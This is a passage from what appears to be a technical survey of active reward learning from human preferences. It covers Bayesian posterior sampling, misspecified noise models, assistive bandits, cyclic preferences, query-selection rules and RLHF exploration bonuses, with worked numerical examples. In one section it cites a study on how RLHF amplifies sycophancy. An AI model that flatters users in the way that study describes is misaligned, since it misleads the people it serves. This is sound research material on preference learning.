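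A less rational teacher can be the better choice even when prices are equal. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), an earlier study with known values of $\beta$ and randomly chosen questions, found that less rational teachers are often more informative. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the difference is 1 or 3. A teacher who never makes mistakes picks A in both cases, so the answer reveals nothing new. A teacher with $\beta=1$ picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is.

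The size of the difference matters when arms are gambles. If one arm always produces a middling item and another produces either the best or the worst, the learner can't choose between them by knowing only how the three items rank. But each answer from a noisy teacher provides little information (0.07 bits in this example, if both differences are equally likely), and the learner has to know how noisy the teacher is. The first version of *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (Freedman et al., 2023) therefore includes a procedure for estimating $\beta$.

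Freedman and colleagues' method chooses between pulling an arm and asking a teacher by modeling the hidden-utility bandit as a partially observable decision process, the same kind of model Boutilier used, and planning ahead. Planning can weigh the cost of asking each teacher against all the possible later uses of the answer, taking into account how many rounds remain, which the information ratio leaves out. Jeon and Van Roy object that such planners don't scale to large problems. Planning seems the better choice for a handful of arms and teachers, as in Freedman and colleagues' vaccine-testing case. For anything that involves a neural network, the learner will probably need a rule that looks only one round ahead.

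### Free statements and fixed budgets

Users volunteer some information about their preferences, so the learner doesn't have to ask for it. Someone who requests a "cheap and clean hotel" has revealed two priorities and their order. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) treats such requests as partial rankings of objectives, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items. After $t$ requests that each name $m$ objectives on average, the learner's error in estimating relative priorities shrinks as $1/\sqrt{mt}$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's guarantee allows users to make these requests at a constant rate indefinitely. If each request had a fixed cost to the learner, the total cost would grow linearly with time.

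But they also prove that a learner that relies on these statements alone has linear regret. As with rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the model's predictions. Adding a constant to the rewards of the three styles left their order unchanged, but adding a constant to the weights can change which option is best. Suppose one hotel scores 0.8 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. The first hotel is better for a user with weights (1, 0) and the second is better for a user with weights (3, 2), yet both users are equally likely to mention price first. Cao and colleagues solve this by combining the statements with the satisfaction users report after each choice. Their algorithm uses confidence bounds instead of posterior samples.

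Other systems limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows five questions to a new user. In its example, a person with a headache asks an assistant for advice. A pregnant woman may not know that she needs to avoid ibuprofen, while a runner with a race tomorrow wants ibuprofen. A task like this has 20 to 30 aspects that could matter, but each user cares about only two to four of them.

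Pep, a preference elicitation method, first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For a new user, it keeps a posterior over a short numerical description of that user, asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule. After five answers, it predicts the rest of the profile, and a language model then writes the response. On four sets of problems with simulated users, the responses matched the user's preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. When two users answered the same question differently, Pep changed its next question in 39–62% of cases, compared with 0–28% for the trained questioner. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained questioner asked every user the same questions.

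Most of this gain came from the learned correlations. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per user, though that is a fifth of the five-question budget. A fixed budget gives the learner no reason to stop early. Pep asks its fifth question even if the first three gave it enough information, whereas a learner penalized for each question would compare the penalty with what the answer could still change.

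## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Every posterior update relies on the assumed choice model. If that model is wrong, more answers don't correct it. The posterior may still narrow to a single reward function, which could be the wrong one.

### A misjudged noise level

Suppose the user's true rewards for styles A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The user is busy and answers carelessly. The learner assumes that the rationality parameter $\beta$, which multiplies reward differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, is 1, but for this user it is 0.1. The user therefore picks A over C only 55% of the time, while the learner predicts 88%.

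The learner asks about A and C 20 times, and the user picks A 11 times. The true function predicted about 18 choices of A, while the other two functions, which put C one unit ahead, predicted about 5. Both predictions are well off, but the formula makes 11 choices of A more likely under the other two functions, so the probability of the true function falls from 0.5 to 0.04. The learner is 96% sure that the user prefers C to A, although the user picked A more often. With the right $\beta$, the same answers would have given the true function a probability of 0.56. With the wrong $\beta$, 100 answers with 55 for A would reduce its probability to less than one in ten million.

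As answers accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that minimise

$$\sum_q w_q\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^*(\cdot\mid q)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid r,q)\bigr)$$

where $w_q$ is the share of questions that are $q$, $P^*$ is how the person really answers, and KL is the divergence between the two distributions of answers. If the choice model is right, the true function has a divergence of zero whatever the learner asks. If it is wrong, the result can depend on the questions. In the example, questions about A and C favour C's function over A's, questions about B and C favour B's over C's, and questions about A and B favour A's over B's. A learner that always asks about its two leading candidates could go round this circle without ever settling.

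*Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, warns that a wrong likelihood gives misleading uncertainty ranges even with unlimited data. Here the harm occurs because the three candidates fix the size of the rewards. A learner that could shrink all its rewards would have put A ahead of C by 0.2 and ranked the styles correctly. But it would then infer that the user hardly cares about style, and might conclude that questions weren't worth asking.

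Assuming too much noise is usually safer than assuming too little. If the true $\beta$ is 1 but the learner assumes 0.1, and the user picks A 18 times out of 20, the learner gives the true function a probability of 0.91. The learner is too cautious, but it favors the right function. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations and recommend erring toward a low $\beta$. But they also found that when simulated people were much better at comparing than at demonstrating, a learner with the default $\beta$ of 1 underestimated how reliable their comparisons were and asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

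### How much damage can a small error do?

In theory, even a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for learning from demonstrations with continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a true model of the person that is as close to the assumed one as you like but still leads to such an error. The two models differ only at the actions in the data set, in spikes so narrow that they barely change the overall distribution of behaviour.

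Real people's quirks are unlikely to coincide with the recorded actions like this. Hong and colleagues therefore add the condition that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding never makes a person more likely to choose vanilla. The expected squared error in $\theta$ is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between the true and assumed models, where $c$ measures the strength of the concavity. In their experiments, which included a bias derived from real people's demonstrations, small modelling errors led to small reward errors. This is good evidence that improving a model of the person improves the inferred rewards, but it doesn't cover large errors like the one about the careless user.

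Systematic biases can be worse than noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that the learner did far worse when it wrongly assumed their mistakes were random than when it knew about the biases. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby without seeing a large one further away. A learner that assumes the person saw both concludes that the small reward must be almost as good as the large one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't properly assess a cheaper product and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot then infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the learner mistakes the person's best available option for the worst, and its estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward function.

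### People who are still finding out what they like

A user who has never seen a report in style C can't reliably say whether it is better than one in style A. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person. In each round, the person requests an arm, and the assistant pulls that arm or a different one. The person then sees the reward, but the assistant sees only the requests and its own pulls.

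If the person already knows what they like and merely makes random slips, the assistant can just deliver the most requested arm. Let $f_i$ be the frequency with which the person requests arm $i$, $\mu_i$ the arm's average reward, and $*$ the best arm. The total expected regret, over any number of rounds, is at most

$$\sum_{i\neq *}\frac{\mu_*-\mu_i}{\bigl(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i}\bigr)^2}$$

A user whose rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and who requests them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, would lose an average of 0.42 per report on their own. With the assistant, the user loses at most about 17 in total.

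The same rule can fail badly if the person is still learning which option is better. Suppose the user knows that style A succeeds half the time, and tries style B without knowing that it succeeds 80% of the time. The first B report fails one time in five, and a user who always requests the style with the best record so far then goes back to A. The assistant takes these requests as evidence that A is better and keeps delivering it. Neither tries B again, so the user loses an average of 0.3 successes per report. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret need not tend to zero in such cases.

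The assistant can avoid this by exploring on the person's behalf, so that the person has enough experience to judge the arms. It keeps delivering every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise delivers the one the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret then tends to zero, provided that the arm the person requests most often is the one with the best average so far.

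An assistant can succeed only if the person's requests carry enough information about which arm is best. If all $N$ arms are equally likely to be best, picking a wrong one with probability at most $f$ requires at least $(1-f)\log_2N-1$ bits. With 16 styles and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. A person who has learned a lot can therefore still be hard to help if their requests don't show what they have learned.

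A person using the "win-stay-lose-shift" strategy requests the same arm again after a success and a random other arm after a failure. This is a poor way to learn, because the person abandons even the best arm after every failure, and regret grows in proportion to time. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last report succeeded, so it can run the best possible bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself.

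In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, people who used this strategy lost about 7.2 alone and 3.5 with help. People who used the near-optimal Gittins index strategy lost 3.2 alone and about 3.9 with help. An ideal assistant would have left their choices unchanged, but the trained neural network was only approximately optimal. Help improved the results of people who used Thompson sampling by only 0.6, because their random choices made it hard to tell what they had learned. So people who learn better alone don't always do better with help.

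After five requests, an assistant that wrongly assumed that people choose near-optimally had a worse estimate than its prior for three of the five kinds of learner. Its help also left four of the five worse off than no help would have. An assistant trained to help a mostly greedy learner improved results for all four imperfect strategies. All the learners were simulated, so it is unclear which strategy an assistant should expect from a real user.

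*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who watches any learner whose average regret tends to zero. The observer can identify good actions by copying the learner's latest one, but no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward function. For example, a user who ends up always requesting A gives no evidence about whether B is better than C, which matters once A is unavailable. If the learner instead keeps making softmax mistakes while its reward estimates converge to the truth, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant from how often the learner chooses each action.

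### Raters of differing reliability

Raters can also be wrong about what the user wants. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, use stored comparisons from such a rater to give a bandit learner a head start. Their algorithm, *warmPref-PS*, then does ordinary Thompson sampling with numerical rewards from the user. Its model of the rater is the one in PSPL, the algorithm for trajectories described earlier. (Both appear in the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025).)

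In that model, the rater answers according to a personal estimate $\vartheta$ of the true reward parameters $\theta$. If the rater preferred option $a_n^+$ to option $a_n^-$ in comparison $n$, the likelihood of the stored data is

$$P(D_0\mid\theta)=\int\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\vartheta^\top(a_n^+-a_n^-)}}\;\mathcal N\!\left(\vartheta;\,\theta,\,I/\lambda^2\right)d\vartheta$$

Asking a rater many questions averages out the careless answers that a low $\beta$ describes, but not the mistaken opinions that a low $\lambda$ describes. Suppose a rater's answers show beyond doubt that they value A one unit more than B. With a flat prior and $\lambda=1$, the probability that A really is better is 0.76, however many more questions the rater answers. A second, independent rater with the same opinion would raise it to 0.84. With $\lambda=10$, one rater would be enough for near-certainty.

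The product has to stay inside the integral, because all the answers depend on the same mistaken opinions of the rater. The paper's formula for the starting distribution instead treats the answers as independent given $\theta$, which is correct only for a perfectly informed rater. The practical version of the algorithm avoids this problem by drawing $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ together, using the Bayesian bootstrap described earlier. Its loss function has terms for the user's rewards, the rater's answers, the gap between $\theta$ and $\vartheta$, and the prior.

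In simulations with 10 options and 100 rounds, five stored comparisons from a "mediocre" rater reduced regret by 25–50%. In another test with more comparisons, regret fell from 58 to 33. The algorithm still beat the others when it estimated $\beta$ from the data and when it used the wrong $\beta$ or $\lambda$, though its advantage shrank as the errors in those values grew. However, the two Thompson sampling baselines did not use the stored comparisons, so much of the gain may come from having that data rather than from modelling the rater's competence. The "mediocre" rater was also fairly accurate. With a $\beta$ of 5, it chose the better option 92% of the time when the options differed by only half a unit. The data were synthetic, and most results average just five runs.

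### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes no reward function fits. Suppose three colleagues share the assistant, and each has a different one of the three reward functions in the running example. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each colleague is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out that this can happen in any population, and that problems with no overall winner arise regularly in practice.

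In such a cycle there is no Condorcet winner, which would have to beat every other option. A Copeland winner, which beats the most others, always exists, but there may be ties. Dudík and colleagues propose a different target, the *von Neumann winner*. This is a lottery over options that wins at least half the time against every option, so

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for all } j$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. It always exists, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games.

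Suppose one user prefers style A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. Each style beats exactly one other, so there is no Condorcet winner and all three are Copeland winners. The von Neumann winner assigns probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 to A, B and C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank A first, because A wins most often. If the learner mostly asked about A and C, the same model would rank C above A.

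With cyclic preferences, the fitted rewards can therefore depend as much on which questions were asked as on the user's tastes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups. The true preferences favour the first group by a log-odds measure, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives that group the lower average reward, even with unlimited data.

Adding duplicate options can change the Copeland winner. If the learner adds an identical copy of B to a cycle of three styles, A becomes the only Copeland winner because it beats both B and the copy, which tie with each other. The von Neumann winner just splits B's share between B and the copy. This matters when the options are policies, since many of them may behave identically.

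| Method | Target when preferences form a cycle | What has been proved |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling over reward functions | None | Nothing for cycles; the best fit depends on the questions |
| Self-Sparring | None | Convergence only under a condition that rules out cycles |
| Double Thompson sampling over win probabilities (Wu and Liu) | Copeland winner | Regret of order $K^2\log T$ for $K$ options, if no pair is exactly tied |
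| Two competing copies of the bandit algorithm Exp4.P (Dudík and colleagues) | von Neumann winner | Average regret tends to zero, but this isn't posterior sampling |

Posterior sampling might be able to find a von Neumann winner too. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) shows that ordinary Thompson sampling can have regret that grows in proportion to time in a zero-sum game, because an opponent can make it lose without teaching it anything. That result does not cover a single learner that controls both sides. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that such a learner can succeed by drawing one payoff matrix from the posterior and playing its equilibrium. If the true game has a single equilibrium, the total shortfall grows no faster than $\sqrt T$.

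Their theorem assumes numerical payoffs with Gaussian noise. Adapting the method to comparisons by using one posterior draw to choose both options would fail. Whenever the draw contains a Condorcet winner, an option preferred to every other in pairwise comparisons, the learner would compare that option with itself and learn nothing. Using a separate draw for each option might solve this, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

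A lottery may also serve people worse than separate reward functions would. For the three colleagues, the lottery delivers each style a third of the time, which is worth 1 on average to each of them. Learning a separate reward function for each colleague would remove the cycle and let the assistant give each of them their favourite style, worth 2. A learner should therefore check whether its data mix people or contexts before abandoning reward functions.

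### Remedies and their limits

The learner can infer the noise level instead of assuming it. Suppose it gives $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ equal prior probability for the careless user. After the same 20 answers, it is 98% sure that $\beta=0.1$, and it gives the true function a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.04. This works because the candidate functions fix the size of the rewards. If they don't, the learner can't distinguish a careful user with weak preferences from a careless user with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the learner then needs calibration data, in which the person answers according to a reward function the learner already knows.

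Ghosal and colleagues calibrated $\beta$ in this way with five answers for each of four known reward functions. In a study with seven people, calibration helped with demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control interface was slippery. It made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which of the two to ask for. But it is hard to get someone to adopt a reward function on request, and people may be more careful in a calibration exercise than when they are busy.

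Another option is to assume that a fixed share of answers, say 10%, is random, which keeps any single answer from counting too heavily. For the careless user, this would raise the probability of the true function only from 0.04 to 0.13, because far more than 10% of that user's answers are effectively random.

Richer choice models can account for short-sightedness, limited options or learning. They help if they describe how the person actually departs from the simple model, but the wrong one can do harm. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an assistant designed for a Gittins index learner made most of the other learners worse off. Richer models also need more data. A model without a reward function can represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), but with 100 options it requires estimating 4,950 win probabilities instead of 99 differences in reward.

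Finally, the learner can check whether its model predicts the answers. For the careless user, the functions favoured by the posterior predicted about 5 choices of A in 20, and the chance of seeing 11 or more was below 1%. That should prompt the learner to doubt its choice model, even though the posterior looks confident. This check only detects errors that cause bad predictions. Ghosal and colleagues found that some short-sighted behaviour fitted the standard model almost perfectly under many different reward functions, so a good fit didn't identify the true one.

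Checking the model also requires asking questions that posterior sampling tends to avoid. To detect a cycle, the learner has to keep comparing B with C after both look worse than A. If the three colleagues answer with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, each majority preference in their cycle is only 53% to 47%, so the learner needs about 1,300 comparisons to distinguish one from a tie.

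## How does it compare with other ways of learning rewards?

Other methods ask different questions from posterior sampling, and some ask none. Which of them does best depends heavily on how one keeps score.

### What makes a comparison fair?

For a fair comparison, two methods should have the same feedback and the same access to a simulator, and be judged by the same measure. Feedback matters because a demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison, and a learner with stored data starts out knowing more. Simulator access matters because, as Novoseller and colleagues point out, many preference-based algorithms run many simulated episodes between questions so that they can ask fewer of them. The measure matters because counting only questions favours those algorithms, while counting episodes favours Dueling Posterior Sampling.

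The choice of measure alone can reverse a ranking of methods. In the running example, the candidate functions (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how four rules perform after one question. Infomax selects the question whose answer the candidate functions disagree about most, and expected value of information selects the one expected to most improve the next recommendation. Double Thompson sampling redraws until its two options differ.

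| Rule | First question | Information gained (bits) | Chance of naming the best style | Average value of the recommendation | Average shortfall of the pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | Each pair a third of the time | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A–B 51%, A–C 33%, B–C 16% | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.46 | 0.96 |
| Infomax | A–C | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Expected value of information | A–B | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.85 |

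Infomax gains the most information and is the most accurate at identifying the best style. Expected value of information produces the most valuable recommendations and the best reports for the user to read along the way. Double Thompson sampling isn't the best on any of these measures. After two questions, the average recommendation is worth 1.66 with expected value of information, 1.61 with double Thompson sampling, 1.60 with infomax and 1.55 with random pairs, so the order by recommendation value doesn't change.

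This is one tiny problem with an exact posterior, where the learner can evaluate every question. The main reasons to use posterior sampling are that it needs only two draws and two optimisations, however many pairs there are, and that it keeps exploring when rules that look one question ahead assign no value to exploring.

### Passive collection

In *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) call a system passive if it learns about preferences only as a by-product of its recommendations, as most film and music services do. Labelling projects are passive in a related sense when they pick pairs at random, or use whatever pairs a model produces, without considering how informative the answers would be.

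Random pairs do nearly as well as anything else when there are three styles, but with a hundred styles a random pair includes the best one only 2% of the time. This matters less if the styles share features, because comparing two mediocre reports can still teach the learner about the person's preferences for length or tables. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, notes that uniform sampling is known to be competitive on real problems whose features cover the space fairly evenly.

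They also show that random selection can fail when only one question in a list of $L$ reveals anything about some feature. It asks that question once every $L$ rounds on average, so the guaranteed squared error in the predicted rewards falls only as $dL/n$ after $n$ questions about $d$ features. A learner that asks the question often enough can achieve a bound of $d^2/n$. With 5 features and 1,000 possible questions, the first bound is 200 times larger.

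Passive collection also has practical advantages. Many people can answer at once without waiting for a posterior update, and the data still include the unpromising pairs that would reveal cyclic preferences or a choice model that fits badly. It is a sensible default when answers are easy to get.

### Questions chosen for information

Infomax asks about the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference,

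$$\operatorname{Var}_{r}\bigl[P(a\succ b\mid r)\bigr],$$

where $r$ comes from the posterior. In the running example, the variances are 0.079 for A–B, 0.094 for A–C and 0.060 for B–C. Infomax therefore always starts with A–C, which separates the most probable function from the other two, while double Thompson sampling starts with A–B most often because A and B are the two styles most likely to be best.

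A–C is the better question if every mistake is equally bad or the goal is to learn the whole reward function, while A–B is better if a decent second choice is acceptable. The worst mistake here is to write A for a user who values it at 0. This can happen only under (0, 2, 1), and A–B separates that function from the others. If the user prefers B to A, the learner can recommend B, which is then worth 1.47 on average. If the user prefers C to A, the learner still has to choose between B and C, and the better of these is worth only 1.20.

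Infomax can also waste questions on options that nobody would choose. Add two poor styles, E and F, one worth −1 and the other −3, with either order equally likely. The variance for E–F is 0.145, so infomax asks about them first, although no answer could change what the assistant should write. Posterior sampling never pairs them, because neither is best under any function. But E–F is worth asking about if the good styles might become unavailable later, or if the learned rewards will be used to judge options that don't exist yet.

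A related rule measures information directly. If $y$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy, a question's *information gain* is

$$H(y)-\mathbb E_r\bigl[H(y\mid r)\bigr]$$

The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function, because people answer noisily. In the example, A–B and A–C have almost the same first term (0.99 and 0.98 bits), but A–C has less noise (0.68 bits against 0.75) because the most probable function puts A two units ahead of C. When the predictions don't vary much, the information gain in natural units is about the variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average predicted preference. Infomax and information gain therefore usually agree when $p$ is near one half.

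In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) choose each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of reward functions. They bound the number of questions this takes to converge. In simulated driving, their learner found the right reward function faster than one that didn't choose its questions actively and one that didn't construct new trajectories to ask about. They also tested the learner with people.

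A noisy answer, however, doesn't eliminate any reward function, and the "volume removed" is the weight that Bayes' rule takes away before rescaling. A rule that maximises the removal guaranteed under either answer gives A–B a score of 0.45, A–C 0.43 and B–C 0.39. But comparing A with itself gets the highest possible score, 0.50, because either answer halves every weight, even though the learner finds out nothing. Any two options that the user is sure to like equally also score 0.50, so leaving out identical options solves only the most obvious case.

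*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes the wider problem that a robot naively minimising its own uncertainty may ask questions people find very hard to answer. It proposes balancing how much a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give it confidently, and finds that maximising information gain leads to easier questions. Posterior sampling does not account for difficulty, so two draws may well produce two excellent reports that the user can hardly tell apart.

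### Optimal design and near-ties

*Optimal design* is an older statistical approach that plans all the questions before the first answer. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in question $i$, and $\pi_i$ the share of the budget that goes to it. A *D-optimal* design picks the shares that maximise

$$\log\det\Bigl(\sum_i \pi_i z_i z_i^\top\Bigr),$$

which makes the region of plausible reward parameters as small as possible. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest prediction variance over all questions. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the two designs are the same, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend this to questions in which people rate or rank a whole list.

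If the learner treats the three styles' rewards as unrelated, the optimal design asks about each pair a third of the time, as random selection would. It does better than random selection when some features are rare. In a simulation with 400 questions, four possible answers to each and 36 features, Mukherjee and colleagues found that their design ordered the answers as well with 60 rankings as the closest competitors did with 100. The reduction was larger on two sets of language-model data. The design fixes its questions before any answers arrive, so it suits a labelling project that has to send them all out at once. For a single user, it wastes questions on options that the first few answers have already ruled out.

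Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, raise another objection. Standard designs consider only how wide each confidence interval is, not where it lies. If the interval for "how much better is A than B?" runs from 1 to 5, the learner is unsure about the size of the difference but already knows the order. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower, yet the order is open. Their greedy rule therefore asks the question with the largest

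$$D_t(z)-\bigl|\hat\theta_t^\top z\bigr|,$$

where $D_t(z)$ is half the interval's width and $\hat\theta_t^\top z$ is the estimated difference in reward. The result is positive only if the interval contains zero.

Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a reward difference of 1 except one, whose difference is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule based on width alone spreads its questions evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them to order every pair correctly. The greedy rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With ten pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 1,000 questions versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm and show that the main term in the number of questions it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum, as long as no reward difference is too large. By their formula, the factor is about 1.2 if the largest difference is 2,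 and 19 if it is 5.

That algorithm must repeat every question from its main phase at the end, because its confidence bound is valid only for questions chosen without regard to earlier answers. A Bayesian learner avoids this repetition, since its posterior remains correct when it chooses questions adaptively.

The goal in this work is to order every pair, which is why it focuses on near-ties. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. But people answer questions about near-ties least reliably. When two options differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 52–48 split. A learner that only has to recommend something also loses almost nothing by confusing two nearly equal options. Posterior sampling shares this weakness to some extent, because it keeps drawing both of the top two options when they are nearly equal, but it ignores near-ties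 among lower-ranked options.

### Questions chosen to improve the decision

*Expected value of information* scores a question by how much better the learner's recommendation will be, on average, once it has the answer. For a set $S$ from which the person picks a favourite,

$$\text{EVOI}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ chosen})\,\max_a\mathbb E\bigl[r(a)\mid x\text{ chosen}\bigr]-\max_a\mathbb E[r(a)]$$

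In the running example, this rule favours A–B and would never select a question about E and F. But it is very slow to compute directly, because every possible answer to every possible question requires a new optimisation.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut. Suppose that the learner has to show the user $k$ options, and the user keeps the best one. The best set to show for this purpose turns out to be the best question as well. If the user makes no mistakes, the argument has three steps:

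1. Take any set $S$ and use it as a question. For each answer, note what the learner would then recommend, and collect these recommendations into a new set $T(S)$.
2. Showing $T(S)$ and letting the user keep the best option is worth at least as much as asking about $S$ and then recommending. The user can always take what the learner would have recommended, and may do better.
3. The best set to show is worth at least as much as $T(S)$, and asking about it is worth at least as much as showing it. No other question can therefore beat it.

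With error-free answers, showing A and B is worth 1.8 on average, showing A and C 1.7, and showing B and C 1.5. Asking about a pair and then recommending a style is worth the same as showing that pair. The options with the highest averages don't always make the best set. If we add a style D that is worth 1.5 under every function, D and A have the two highest averages. But showing D and A is worth 1.75, less than the 1.8 for A and B.

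The result still holds if people pick each wrong option with a small constant probability, provided the learner may show fewer than $k$ distinct options. Under the logistic model, the best set to show is provably close to the best question. In Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, finding the best question among 506 products took two weeks by direct calculation and two days by the shortcut. A greedy version took 0.93 seconds, and *query iteration*, which keeps replacing $S$ with $T(S)$ until it stops changing, took 0.05 seconds, about as little computation as posterior sampling requires.

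Query iteration has no guarantee, though. In the running example with error-free answers, a learner that starts from B and C will recommend B if the user picks B, and C if the user picks C. It therefore never changes this pair, although it is the worst of the three. The same happens with the other two pairs, so the learner always ends with the pair it started from.

The 2011 paper's subtitle, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", is true under the paper's assumptions, which include that only the best option shown counts, as in weak regret. The trade-off returns if the user has to read both reports. Showing A twice then gives an average shortfall of 0.80 but no information about the user's preferences, while showing A and B gives some information but raises the average shortfall to 0.85.

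The other important assumption is that the learner looks only one question ahead, which leads to the weakness that Boutilier found. After "A over B" and "A over C", no single further answer would change the recommendation, so the learner gives every question a value of zero. If it stopped here, it would make the wrong recommendation for 13% of users who gave those answers, whereas double Thompson sampling would keep asking questions, mostly comparing A with C. Expected value of information is the best choice when the learner can ask only a few questions and has a good model of the user, but posterior sampling is safer over a long run.

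### Optimism and exploration bonuses

An optimistic learner acts on the highest reward that each option could plausibly have. Like posterior sampling, it tries uncertain options and drops them once the evidence is clear, but it doesn't randomise or weigh hypotheses by their probability. In the running example, all three styles are worth 2 under some function, so at first an optimistic learner has no reason to prefer any pair. If it discards functions with a probability below 5%, then after "A over B" and "A over C" it compares A with C every time. Treating all the remaining functions equally benefits users with unusual tastes and makes worst-case guarantees easier to prove, but it also leads the learner to choose comparisons based on unlikely functions.

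Its main appeal today is for very large models, where a posterior is hard to maintain. Developers can instead add an *exploration bonus* to the training objective, to push the model towards responses it has rarely tried. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common form of this bonus doesn't work. That bonus rewards the reward model $r$ for making

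$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

large, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and the penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to it. The intention is to inflate the rewards of untested responses. But comparisons determine only differences in reward, so training can raise this quantity just by adding the same number to every response. That alters neither the predicted preferences nor the policy. With some other penalties the effect is worse, and the bonus pushes the policy towards responses that the original model already gives often.

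Li and colleagues propose bonuses that grow as a response becomes less likely under the current policy, and prove that these favour rarely sampled responses. They also show that several earlier methods worked in practice because they used an approximation of the faulty formula that happens to have this property. In tests on language models, the corrected bonuses raised average win rates by one or two percentage points. However, the value of a rare response isn't always uncertain. The learner may already have good reason to think the response is bad, and posterior sampling would take that into account.

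Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to measuring uncertainty. Their bonus for a pair of responses is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},$$

where $\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $V$ sums up the comparisons so far. It is large in directions that past comparisons haven't covered. This is the same quantity that determines how much a Gaussian posterior's draws would vary for that pair.

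The paper's regret bound is less of an advance than it appears. The exploration part is of order $d\sqrt T$ in the worst case, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ if the comparisons have variation of at least $\gamma$ in every direction. But the paper assumes that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so the variation over all $d$ directions adds up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. The second expression is therefore never smaller than the first.

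The practical version also makes very little use of the uncertainty term. It adds the term inside a logistic function for pairs already collected, and at the default setting this changes a typical pair's weight in the exploration bonus by no more than 2%. The method did slightly better than competing methods on most language-model benchmarks, but it isn't clear how much of that advantage comes from tracking uncertainty.

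### Learning from demonstrations

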